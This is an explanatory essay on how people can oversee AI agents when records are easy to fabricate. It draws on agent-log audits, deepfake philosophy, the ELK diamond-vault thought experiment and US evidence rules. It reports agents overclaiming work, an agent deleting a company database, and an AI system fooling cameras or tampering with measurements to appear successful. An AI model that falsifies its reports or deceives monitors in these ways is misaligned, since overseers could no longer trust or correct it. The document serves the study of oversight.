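# Human firsthand observation as a basis for AI oversight when evidence is cheap to fabricate

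## Firsthand observation, attestation and records: the basic terms

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system has done and can stop or correct it. They seldom watch the system work, and instead look at the logs, written reports, screenshots and sometimes video it leaves behind. A *record* is any stored trace that someone offers as evidence of an event. Software can now produce convincing false records of most kinds within seconds. A much older way to establish a fact is to find a person who saw it and will take responsibility for saying so. *Firsthand observation* means perceiving an event or object directly, rather than through a record made by someone or something else. Courts, auditors and inspectors have long relied on it. Whether it can help people oversee AI depends on which fact is in dispute and what the witness saw.

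### A restored backup

Suppose a company loses its database of customer orders overnight. An AI agent (a language model with tools that let it run commands and change files) restores the latest backup, runs a test and tells the head of operations that the restore is complete and the test passed. She is the overseer, and she can do four things before she tells the sales staff to go back to work.

She can read the report, but this check relies only on the agent's word, because the same model that did the work, or failed to do it, also wrote the report. Agents sometimes report work that their own transcripts show they did not do, which is called *overclaiming*.

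She can read the log, but its value as evidence depends on which program wrote it. In most agent products that program is the harness, the code that calls tools for the model and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. (A language model did the auditing and had to quote the file and line for each verdict; a model from another vendor also found none.) So the log is usually a more detailed version of the same party's account.

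She can ask a colleague whether it works, but his answer is only as reliable as what he looked at. If he signed in and pulled up an order, he is a witness, but if he read the agent's message, he is only repeating the agent's report. The same goes for a second AI agent that checks the first. When two agents run on the same substrate and confirm each other, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) counts them as one opinion.

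Or she can open a restored file. She looks up an order she took herself on Friday and finds the right customer and the right amount. An empty or invented file would probably fail this check, since she is comparing it with her own memory, which the agent did not supply. But she has learned only that one order is in the table this morning. She did not see the restore happen or the test run, she does not know whether the other tables are complete, and she is trusting her own computer to display what is on the disk.

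The difference between what someone saw and what they concluded from it matters in real cases too. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, whose software rental businesses use for bookings. The backups were stored so close to the main database that the deletion removed them too, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane, posting for PocketOS, wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that the data was back, Euronews (2026) reported. The hosting company, Railway, told Live Science that it had restored the data and keeps separate disaster backups. Crane correctly saw that the reservations were missing, but only inferred that they were lost, because only Railway could see what copies remained.

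### From the event to the reviewer

Between the restore and the overseer's decision there is a chain of steps, and a falsehood can enter at each of them.

| Step | In the backup example | How a falsehood can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The restore command runs and files appear on the disk | The agent restores an empty file, or writes a test that cannot fail, so that an accurate log describes a hollow success |
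| Sensor or log | A program notes the command, its output and the time | The program omits, changes or invents an entry |
| Report | The model writes its summary | The summary describes work that never took place |
| Reviewer | The overseer reads the summary, perhaps with a screenshot | Someone substitutes a generated screenshot, or writes under another person's name |

Most attempts to secure this chain focus on the log, usually by sealing it. One such seal, a hash chain, computes a short fingerprint of each entry together with the one before it, so that any later edit breaks the sequence. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because a seal protects an entry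 only after it is written and does not establish that the entry is true.

Logs can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. In one set of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved 19 logs that looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made, because it rejects certain replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Careful reading also misses many alterations. When the researchers altered one entry in each of 115 logs, human readers, three to a log and deciding by majority, judged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones to be altered.

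The researchers did detect alterations with an *independent log*, which is a record of a system's actions held somewhere the system cannot write to or change. A separate process outside the harness recorded every exchange with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the two accounts mechanically, under rules they had fixed before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most and a single operator ran them all, so the result is good evidence for the principle but only weak evidence about a large company's systems.

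When a command's final output never went back to the model, the outside log held only the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. For the backup, an independent log could therefore establish that the restore program ran during the night and ended without an error, but not that the orders in the table are correct. The overseer can establish that by opening the file, but only for the orders she checks.

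### What a person can attest to

An *attestation* is a statement by an identifiable party that something is so, for which others can hold that party to account. If the overseer's colleague signs the incident ticket, the ticket should make clear what he is attesting to. He might mean that an event happened or a state of affairs held ("I opened the table at nine and Friday's orders were in it"). He might mean that a record is genuine ("this is the file the backup server wrote, and nobody has edited it"). Or he might mean that someone is who he says he is ("the man who rang to say the restore had finished was our contact at the hosting company, and I know him"). People often confuse these claims, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

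*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of journalists and technologists, gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator may establish that the photograph is authentic, meaning that a camera took it and nobody altered it, without establishing whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. An accurate label on a file can also accompany a false account of an event. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The bridge had not collapsed, and the publisher went into administrative detention even though the post accurately labelled the video as AI-generated.

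A file's *provenance* is information on where it came from, what made it and how it was changed. The best-known scheme for supplying it, Content Credentials (from the industry standard C2PA), attaches cryptographically signed provenance data to media files. Provenance helps show whether a record is genuine, which is roughly what courts ask when they require an exhibit to be authenticated, but it does not establish what happened. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the same point about the logs of autonomous systems, arguing that a record cannot establish a finding if it lacks the relation on which the finding depends, however tamper-evident it is. For example, if the backup was already corrupt, a flawless log of the restore command does not settle whether the company's orders are safe.

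Identity is a separate problem. A cryptographic signature ties a file to a key, and *Witnessd* (2026) points out that "Signed by key K" does not establish "authored by human H". Schellmann and colleagues report that the journalists at the workshop often phone an eyewitness to check a picture, but have no reliable way to confirm that they are speaking to a human being. When a witness can be reached only by screen or phone, the listener has to verify the witness too.

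### Approving what a screen shows

Much of what companies call a "human in the loop" involves none of these attestations. A prompt shows a command, and a person clicks to allow it. In the backup example, the overseer might have clicked "allow" before the restore began. Because of that timing, her click would be permission for the restore, not evidence that she saw it happen. Yet the log would contain a line with her name and the word "approved", which is easy to mistake for testimony.

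*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an attachment to an outside address, and the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no grant covering the email. The log supports only the claim that the interface recorded a confirmation. Even a complete set of records would not establish what the user understood or intended.

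Often the user could not have understood much of what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts show commands and not their effects on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the decisive information can also lie outside the prompt. Whether a restore is safe may depend on whether the backup predates the fault that destroyed the database, and the command on the screen does not show this.

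People also approve prompts out of habit. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were presumably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier its default, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so engineers guarding their own systems may well refuse more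 often. Users' rejection of 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval is a hint of this, as people seem to push back more when the screen shows something they can judge.

### Cheap fabrication and unwatched work

Two changes make these distinctions matter more in practice than they did a few years ago. The first is the lower price of *synthetic evidence*, meaning a record that software generated or altered to show something that did not happen as shown. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* lists an image model that renders legible text and produces a picture in four seconds for $0.034, and a video model that costs $0.10 per second of footage. A picture of a monitoring page with a green "restore successful" banner costs a few cents at that rate. An agent that can write to a text log can fabricate a record without an image model. A record can also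 be only partly false. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* describes how easily people can now add or remove details in otherwise authentic footage.

AppZen, which checks expense claims for companies, found no AI-generated items among the fake receipts it flagged in March 2025. By mid-May 2026, they made up 70.8% of the fakes it flagged, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). AppZen's co-founder stresses in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain a tiny fraction of all receipts. PYMNTS recommends matching each receipt against the card company's transaction data. Inspecting receipts more closely would help little, given that people judging synthetic legal images in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) did only slightly better than chance. An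 independent record is therefore enough to verify a purchase, and nobody needs to have witnessed it.

Agreement among several records adds little when they all come from one source. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can produce a long paper trail for a "ghost vendor", a supplier that does not exist. Similarly, Wu and colleagues point out that images generated from the same reference photographs will agree with one another, so their agreement is weak corroboration.

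Fakes that are easy to make also weaken genuine records as evidence. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine record as fake because fakes are known to be common. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers, and many commenters insisted that the video was AI-generated (Poynter, 2026). The stakes are lower in an office, but a contractor responsible for backups can likewise dismiss a real screenshot of a failed restore as AI-generated.

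The other change is that agents do more work unwatched. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. The median was about 45 seconds, so long unwatched runs were still rare. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started with the classifier in place of the prompts by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

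A person who wants to vouch for an agent's work is therefore likely to arrive after it is over, when they can still observe only some of the facts. In the backup example, they can see Friday's orders in the table in the morning, but not the test run, which finished in the night and left only records. Nobody in the building could have seen, at any hour, whether a copy of the customer data went somewhere else during the restore.

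## Theory: when a witness adds information that a record does not

Suppose that, in the backup example, a colleague had stayed late, watched the test run and told the head of operations about it in the morning. The head of operations would then have a witness as well as a log. How much more confident this should make her depends on how often each would be wrong and whether they would tend to be wrong together. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly for video, since the arrival of *deepfakes* (recordings fabricated or altered with machine learning), but most of their arguments also apply to logs.

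### What a record is worth as evidence

Nobody can check everything, so people need some sources they can trust without much checking. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis names direct visual perception as one such source and says video is often the next best thing for people who were not there. He thinks video is losing that position, and argues in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, a video or photograph will be no better evidence than a drawing.

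Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, makes the claim more exact: deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He takes his account of information from Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies signalling. On this account a signal R carries the information that a state of affairs S holds if R is more probable when S holds than when it does not:

P(R | S) > P(R | not-S)

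The amount of information grows with the *likelihood ratio*, P(R | S) / P(R | not-S), which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, explain the idea with snakes. Venomous coral snakes have bright stripes, and so do some harmless milk snakes. If these milk snakes become more common, stripes become a weaker sign of venom for any predator that can't tell the two apart, even though the coral snakes have not changed. Genuine videos likewise become weaker evidence when indistinguishable fakes spread.

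The overseer multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds. Say she starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the test ran. A log entry appears with probability 0.95 if the test ran and 0.01 if it did not. The ratio is 95, so when she sees an entry her odds become 95 to 1 and she should be 99% confident. Now suppose the agent can write to the log and often fills in steps it skipped, which raises the probability of a false entry to 0.5. The ratio drops to 1.9, and the same entry should make her only 66% confident.

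The colleague can be wrong too. Suppose that if the test ran, he reports that it did with probability 0.9. If it did not run, he still reports that it did with probability 0.05, because he misread something or is lying. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which on its own takes her from even odds to 95%. All these rates are made up to show how the sources combine. A real witness's error rate depends heavily on what he saw and how well he saw it.

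| What the overseer has | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the test ran |
|---|---|---|
| A log with a 1% false-entry rate | 95 | 99% |
| A log with a 50% false-entry rate | 1.9 | 66% |
| The witness alone | 18 | 95% |
| The 50% log and an independent witness | 34 | 97% |
| The 50% log and a witness with a one-in-ten chance of having only read it | 12 | 92% |
| The 50% log and a witness who only read it | 1.9 | 66% |

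With these numbers, the log is better evidence than the witness as long as its false-entry rate is below about 5%. If the rate is 1%, adding the witness raises her confidence that the test ran from 99% to 99.9%, which would rarely change a decision. The witness matters more when he contradicts the log. If he says the test did not run, her confidence that it did should still be 91% with the good log, but only 17% with the bad one.

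The false-entry rate is the probability that a false entry appears when the test did not run. It depends not only on how easy the log is to fake, but also on whether anyone has access to it and a reason to falsify it. Much of the disagreement with Fallis is about this distinction. Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate his argument with a video of a politician committing a crime, which has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and perhaps 0.5 afterwards. For a viewer who started at even odds, the ratio would drop from 9 to 1, and the video would carry no information. They agree that deepfakes lower the ratio, but doubt that it falls nearly that far, because a signalling system can tolerate many cheats if other things keep most senders honest.

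### When two sources count as two

Multiplying 1.9 by 18 to get 34 is valid only if the log and the witness go wrong independently. If the test did not run, a false log entry must not make the colleague more likely to say that it did. A colleague who only read the log fails this condition. He will say "it ran" whenever the entry is there, true or false, so his statement has a ratio of 1 and the overseer stays at 66%.

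Even a one-in-ten chance that the witness only read the log and is repeating it lowers his likelihood ratio from 18 to about 6, because the probability of a false "yes" from him rises from 0.05 to 0.145 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05), while the probability of a true one barely changes. So it is worth the overseer asking him how he knows before she asks how sure he is.

A less obvious problem is that the witness and the log can both depend on the same false output. A software test can't be seen directly, so the colleague watched text scrolling in a window. If the agent can print false output, that output reaches both the window and the log, and even an honest, attentive observer will be misled. The head of operations avoids this problem when she checks a restored order against her own memory. A witness's independence depends on where the thing he perceived came from, not on his being human.

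### Whether witnesses depend on recordings

The calculation treats the witness's reliability as fixed, but Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives a reason to doubt this. People accept testimony because they expect speakers to be sincere and competent, and speakers who keep passing on falsehoods become known as liars or idiots. Rini argues that recordings have helped enforce these expectations, which makes them a *backstop* for testimony.

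Recordings do this in two ways. The first, which Rini calls acute correction, is to directly correct what someone has said. For example, Richard Nixon had denied involvement in Watergate for months before a White House tape showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the inquiry. Rini puts more weight on the second, passive regulation, in which people speak more carefully because they know a recording might exist. In 2017 President Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, but he produced none. Many observers took this as support for Comey. Rini adds that Comey knew about Nixon's tapes and so had a strong reason to tell the truth about a meeting in the same office.

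Rini worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. She expects a series of public disputes in which nobody can show whether a damaging recording is real. After enough of these, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever made it, as they already do with a painting, and they could no longer check testimony against it. If she is right, witnesses will become less reliable just when people need them to make up for unreliable records. Suppose the colleague's chance of a false "yes" rose from 0.05 to 0.2 because he no longer feared contradiction. His ratio would fall from 18 to 4.5, and his word alone would raise the overseer's confidence to 82% instead of 95%.

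Rini raises an obvious objection to her own argument, that people have faked photographs for a century and testimony has survived. The most interesting of her replies is that video made up for the unreliability of photographs. When a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm in 2016, the campaign said no camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos were convincing because nobody could have made matching fakes overnight, which is no longer true now that video is so easy to generate.

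The other half of her argument is much less certain. Rini only *suspects* that people have testified falsely less often since recording became widespread, and she has no measurements. She also limits the claim to public events, since few people expect a recording of what they say at home. An office is probably somewhere in between. A colleague who says he stayed until two in the morning knows that the door system, the car park and his own laptop may all have records of when he left. Someone could fake those records too, but would have to think of it and get access to each one.

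Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, challenges both Rini and Fallis, and argues that deepfakes could do major harm in a democracy with sophisticated mass media only under certain conditions. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, suggests in a footnote that people might check different sources of testimony against one another, without treating any one kind as the foundation. In that case, the end of video's special status would be a loss but not a collapse. Rini accepts that people had workable norms of testimony before recordings existed, but replies that nobody alive has practised them, so the transition could be bad even if things eventually settled down.

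### Trust in practices

Habgood-Coote's main argument is that viewers could trust recordings because they relied on a whole group of people who make, process and publish pictures under shared rules. He thinks Rini and the philosophers of photography she draws on are wrong to describe looking at a photograph as close to seeing the thing itself, with no reliance on another person. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who points out that digital manipulation has been easy for years and that news photographs remained trustworthy because news photographers consider manipulation unprofessional and it is punished.

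The history he gives supports this. In 1869, after a photographer sold pictures of "spirits" made by multiple exposure, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. The editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "Everybody 'fakes'". Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote describes how newspaper photographers then built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult. This made cheating an offence against the profession, even though it was no harder to do with a camera than before.

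On this view, deepfakes lower the reliability of a practice that already included misleading edits and false captions, and Habgood-Coote describes Fallis's result as a merely quantitative change. That is fair, but a quantitative change can still be large, and the difference between 1.9 and 95 is most of what the overseer needs to know. The two accounts are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Habgood-Coote explains why a false-entry rate might be 0.01 in one place and 0.5 in another, and the overseer can use Fallis's measure to work out how much that difference should matter.

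Part of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is out of date. He pointed to clumsy fakes from 2022, such as a video in which Volodymyr Zelensky's head did not sit properly on his neck, and to the skill and computing power that good fakes needed. His historical argument does not depend on this, but it is only limited reassurance about logs. Newspaper photographers took decades to establish their norms, and they were identifiable people who could lose their careers. The equivalent for AI agents would be rules for those who build and run the software that keeps the logs. Going by Dai and colleagues' audit of agent frameworks, those rules are not yet in place.

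### What a lie costs

If incentives set the error rates, the next question is whether people and machines have different incentives. Atencia-Linares and Artiga borrow from biology a list of what keeps animal signals mostly honest. The sender and receiver may have a common interest, as when hungry nestlings beg from parents that want them to survive. The sender's body may make the signal hard to fake. When certain spiders compete for a web, each vibrates it, and the vibration depends on the spider's weight. Sending a false signal may harm the sender more than sending a true one. Or other animals may punish cheats, as rhesus macaques do when one of them finds food and fails to call.

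In 2022 Atencia-Linares and Artiga argued that all four applied to photography and video, and the cost of making a convincing deepfake was an important part of their case. That cost has since mostly disappeared, and it never existed for text logs, because a false line takes no more effort to write than a true one. The other three are still useful. An agent and its overseer have a common interest only as far as training rewarded the agent for actual success rather than the appearance of it. An independent log is quite like the spider's vibration if it is stored where the agent can't alter it. People differ most from machines with respect to punishment.

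Habgood-Coote, following the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, notes that a listener can hold a speaker responsible for a false statement but not an instrument for a false reading. Only the people who design, run and maintain the instrument can answer for the reading. The same is true of an AI agent, at least for now. A company can sue the developer or retrain the model, but the agent has no savings or career to lose. The colleague has both, and the overseer knows who he is and will remember next year if he misled her. He could lose his job, and he could be prosecuted for perjury if he repeated the lie under oath.

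She can also ask him what was on the screen when he left and who else was in the building. Each answer gives her something to check, and a liar has to invent answers that fit together without knowing what she already knows. She can ask the agent the same questions, but inventing another false detail takes it no effort.

In a crude model where a witness cares only about money, this protection fails when the gain from lying is greater than the probability of exposure multiplied by the loss that would follow. If the colleague has a 30% chance of getting caught and would lose £50,000 in pay, lying has an expected cost of £15,000, so a £20,000 bribe from the backup contractor would make it worthwhile. Coercion attaches a loss to telling the truth, for example when a manager tells him to sign the report or look for another job. Anonymity cuts the probability of exposure to almost nothing, so a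 note from a shared "operations" account is little better evidence than a line in the log.

Most people do not decide whether to lie this way, and many would refuse the £20,000. But the model helps to show how quickly a witness can lose his value as evidence. If there is an even chance that the contractor has bribed the colleague when the test has failed, the colleague's ratio is below 2, about the same as that of the log the agent can edit. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, which may well be more common than lies.

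Witnesses are also harder than records to corrupt in large numbers. A program that can forge one log entry can forge ten thousand with almost no extra effort, whereas someone who wants to bribe ten witnesses has to approach each of them, and any one of them might report it. This advantage disappears if all ten work for one manager who wants a particular answer.

### Testimony sent through a channel

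So far we have assumed that the colleague speaks to the overseer in person. If he phones her instead, she hears only a voice, which somebody may have synthesised. Rini imagines a politician who says something disastrous in a video interview, and whose staff then insist that the interview was given by an actor using real-time deepfake software. Similarly, a caller with a clone of the colleague's voice could impersonate him and vouch for the test.

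Suppose that, if the test did not run, there is a 0.3 probability that the caller is an impostor who will say it did. The probability of a false "yes" is now 0.335 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), the ratio is 2.7 and the overseer reaches 73%. More generally, if the probability of an impostor in that situation is c, the ratio cannot exceed 1/c, however honest and observant the real colleague is. With c at 0.3, even a perfect witness would raise the ratio to only 3.3, so a better witness will not help her much until she has a better way to reach him.

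She could ask him to send a photograph or video of himself at his desk, but either would be another record and raise the same question. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) describe a similar circular problem in *Deepest Fakes*. "Deepest fakes" are their term for fakes that cost nothing to make and that nobody can distinguish from genuine media by examining the content. Authenticating a recording in a world full of these would require proving that the event happened, which is what the recording was supposed to prove. They also doubt that cameras with built-in authentication will solve the problem, because a forger can point such a camera at a screen playing a fake.

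Taken to its limit, this becomes Descartes's worry that a demon might be deceiving him about everything, and Diamantis and colleagues go through the standard replies. One reply, dogmatism, is that a person may believe what they perceive unless they have specific evidence against it, and the mere possibility of a demon is not specific evidence. That seems a sensible rule for phone calls too. The overseer has no reason to distrust every call from a colleague just because voice cloning exists, but she does have a reason to distrust a call about the restore when a contractor will lose a contract if it failed.

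When she has such a reason, she can ring back on a number she already had, ask about something only the two of them know, or wait and talk to him in person. None of these gives certainty, but each moves her from a channel the forger may control to one he probably does not. She can stop when getting past the next check would be more trouble for the forger than the deception is worth.

### Fake barns

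Some philosophers think that knowledge requires a belief to be not only probably true but also *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have formed it and been wrong. The usual example is a driver in a district full of painted barn fronts who happens to look at the only real barn. He is right that it is a barn, but he would have been wrong if he had looked a moment later, so many philosophers deny that he knows it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* applies this to online video and concludes that deepfakes are making even our true beliefs unsafe. Harris (2022) likewise argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can deprive people of knowledge without giving them false beliefs.

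Matthews (2023) argues in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* that defenders of safety can't reply that good fakes are still rare without giving up one of the main attractions of their view, which is how it handles lotteries. On their view, the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know that it has lost, however long the odds against it, because very little would have to be different for it to have won.

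To decide whether the sales staff can start work, the overseer needs to know how likely she is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be, whether or not her belief counts as knowledge. But the idea of safety does point to a weakness in average error rates. A log that is false in 1% of cases overall may be false in nearly all the cases where someone had a strong reason to falsify it, and those tend to be the cases that matter.

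The driver in the barn example is also observing firsthand, in daylight, without relying on a record. He can still be deceived, but doing so takes timber, paint and access to the roadside, which is much more than it takes to generate a picture of a barn.

### The SmartVault

Most of these difficulties appear together in a thought experiment from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that only it can operate well, and the owners watch through cameras. The system predicts the results of different sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to the owners.

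Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe. In others a thief takes it, and a picture of the diamond ends up in front of the camera. The footage is the same in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the owners can't learn which one happened by studying it more closely. More cameras help only if the system can't fool them too. But the system's internal model of the vault may well distinguish the two outcomes, because the system had to work out what would happen to the diamond in order to predict the footage. The report is about how to train an AI to tell people what it knows in this sense.

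People can only reward answers that they can check. A model that truthfully reports where the diamond is gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe, except when the cameras mislead the person. In those cases, the person would mark the wrong answer as correct.

Now suppose one of the owners walks into the vault. If a picture is propped in front of the camera, she sees it immediately. If the stand is empty, she knows that the diamond is not where the footage showed it, which she could not have learned from further analysis of the video. Her visit settles only whether the diamond is on the stand at that moment.

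If she does see a diamond, she has learned less. It might be a glass copy, which a jeweller with an instrument could rule out but she could not by eye. Or the real diamond might have left the vault last week and come back this morning. The system controls the doors, so it can detect that she is coming and could have the stone in place, which gives her reason to come unannounced and more than once. She also arrives after the system has acted, but the owners wanted to know whether a plan was safe before they approved it, and she cannot observe its results in advance.

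Later researchers tested parts of the problem in experiments. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets in which several measurements all indicate success, either because the task succeeded or because something interfered with the measurements. Their methods for telling the two apart beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew the correct answers.

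Methods like these generally need some cases in which people already know the truth, and visits to the vault are one way to get them. But visits would not remove the original difficulty, because a model trained on the visitors' findings might learn to predict what a visitor would find. Its answer would then be wrong if the diamond on the stand were glass and the visitor couldn't tell.

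## Evidence law: how courts tie records to witnesses

Trial courts have long had to decide which records a jury may see and who must testify about them. In the United States, most of the rules for this are in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern federal trials and which most states have copied with some changes. Suppose the company in the backup example and its contractor go to court over whether the test ran that night. The evidence is the agent's report, the log, a screenshot of the test window and the testimony of the colleague who stayed late.

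### Personal knowledge

Under Rule 602, a witness may testify to something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that he has *personal knowledge* of it, meaning he perceived it. His own testimony can be that evidence. If the colleague says he sat in front of the window while the test ran, he may describe what he saw, and the jury decides whether to believe him. If he only read the log the next morning, he may say that he read it but not that the test ran. Anyone who wants to use the log's contents must then introduce the log itself under the rules for records.

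Expert witnesses are exempt from Rule 602 because their job is to draw conclusions from facts that other people gathered. In criminal trials, defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them limits this exemption. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert violated this right by telling the jury what an absent analyst had written about a drug test. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that lower courts disagree on whether an expert may even rely on such a report without disclosing it. A second analyst who has read the first one's notes is in much the same position as the colleague who has read the log.

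### How a record gets in

Records have to pass a different test, *authentication*, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Lawyers call that party the *proponent* and the other side the *opponent*. Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to offer only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine. The judge decides whether a reasonable jury could make that finding, even if she would not make it herself. If it could, the jury sees the item and decides whether it is genuine.

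This is a low bar. A judge who thinks a video has a 30% chance of being genuine should still admit it if a reasonable juror could believe the witness who vouches for it. The states that copied the rule generally kept the low bar, and Hruska (2026) describes the proponent's burden under Iowa's version as not high.

The rules list several ways to clear the bar, and four of them matter most for machine records.

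| Rule | What the proponent supplies | What it would establish in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | A witness with knowledge, such as the colleague | The screenshot shows the window he watched |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result | The log came from a logging program that works |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate to the same effect | The same, with no witness in court |
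| 902(14) | A certificate that a copy matches the original, usually because their hashes are identical | The exhibit is the same file as the one on the server |

The last two rules date from 2017. Parties had been paying for witnesses to travel to court and give technical testimony that nobody disputed, so the new rules let those witnesses sign a certificate instead. The party offering the record has to give notice, and the opponent can still object. A named person still certifies the record, normally under penalty of perjury, but the jury may never see that person.

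The certificates cover less than a juror might assume. Under Rule 902(14), a technician who has never heard of the restore can certify that two files are identical. The sealed but false logs that Dai and colleagues produced would pass easily, because a perfect copy of a false log has the right hash. Rule 901(b)(9) is more demanding on paper, since the proponent has to show that the system produces accurate results. An honest engineer might find that hard to do for SWE-agent, which saved logs that looked complete but lacked some of the model's actions. Even so, she would only have to persuade the judge that a reasonable jury could accept her evidence. (English criminal courts have started from a presumption that the computer was working.)

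### Photographs with and without a witness

A lawyer can use a photograph to illustrate a witness's testimony. Suppose a woman saw a crash, and a lawyer shows her a photograph of the junction. She says it fairly shows what she saw, and the jury looks at it while she explains where the cars were. She need not have taken the photograph or know anything about the camera, because the jury is relying on her, and the other side can question her about every part of the photograph.

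Now suppose nobody saw the crash, but a camera on a shop front recorded it. Courts admit such footage under the *silent witness* theory, which treats the recording itself as the evidence of what happened. The party offering it usually authenticates it by showing that the camera system was reliable, as in Rule 901(b)(9), and that nobody altered the footage.

A witness who testifies about a recording can be far removed from the event it shows. In Iowa's *State v. Manning*, as Tabor (2025) described it for the state's court of appeals, the jury watched police body-camera footage of a screen playing a shop's surveillance video, which showed Manning punching and kicking a man in a car park. According to the state supreme court's opinion on FindLaw, the police never obtained the original, and prosecutors explained that the shop had given the detective the wrong time stamps. The trial judge invoked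 the silent witness theory, and the jury convicted Manning. The state supreme court later vacated the court of appeals' decision, so the case is more useful as an example of the problem than as a guide to the law.

An officer in that position can swear that he pointed his camera at the screen and recorded what played. He has personal knowledge of the playback, not of the fight. Nobody needed to fake anything in Manning's case, and Manning himself said he had been defending himself. But if the screen had been playing a fake, as in the trick Diamantis and colleagues describe, an honest officer with a reliable camera would have been no protection against it.

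Most of what an AI overseer looks at is silent-witness evidence, meaning records that no witness can check against memory. A screenshot of a test window is an exception if a colleague watched the test, because he can compare it with what he remembers. Forging it would then gain the forger little unless the colleague was also lying or mistaken. If he wasn't there, the screenshot's reliability depends entirely on the program that made it and the people who could have changed it.

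### Oath, perjury and cross-examination

Rule 603 requires a witness to swear or affirm that he will tell the truth, in words meant to impress this duty on his conscience. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison. In the earlier calculation about bribes, an oath raises what the colleague would lose if caught. It does not protect against honest mistakes, because a witness commits perjury only if he does not believe what he says.

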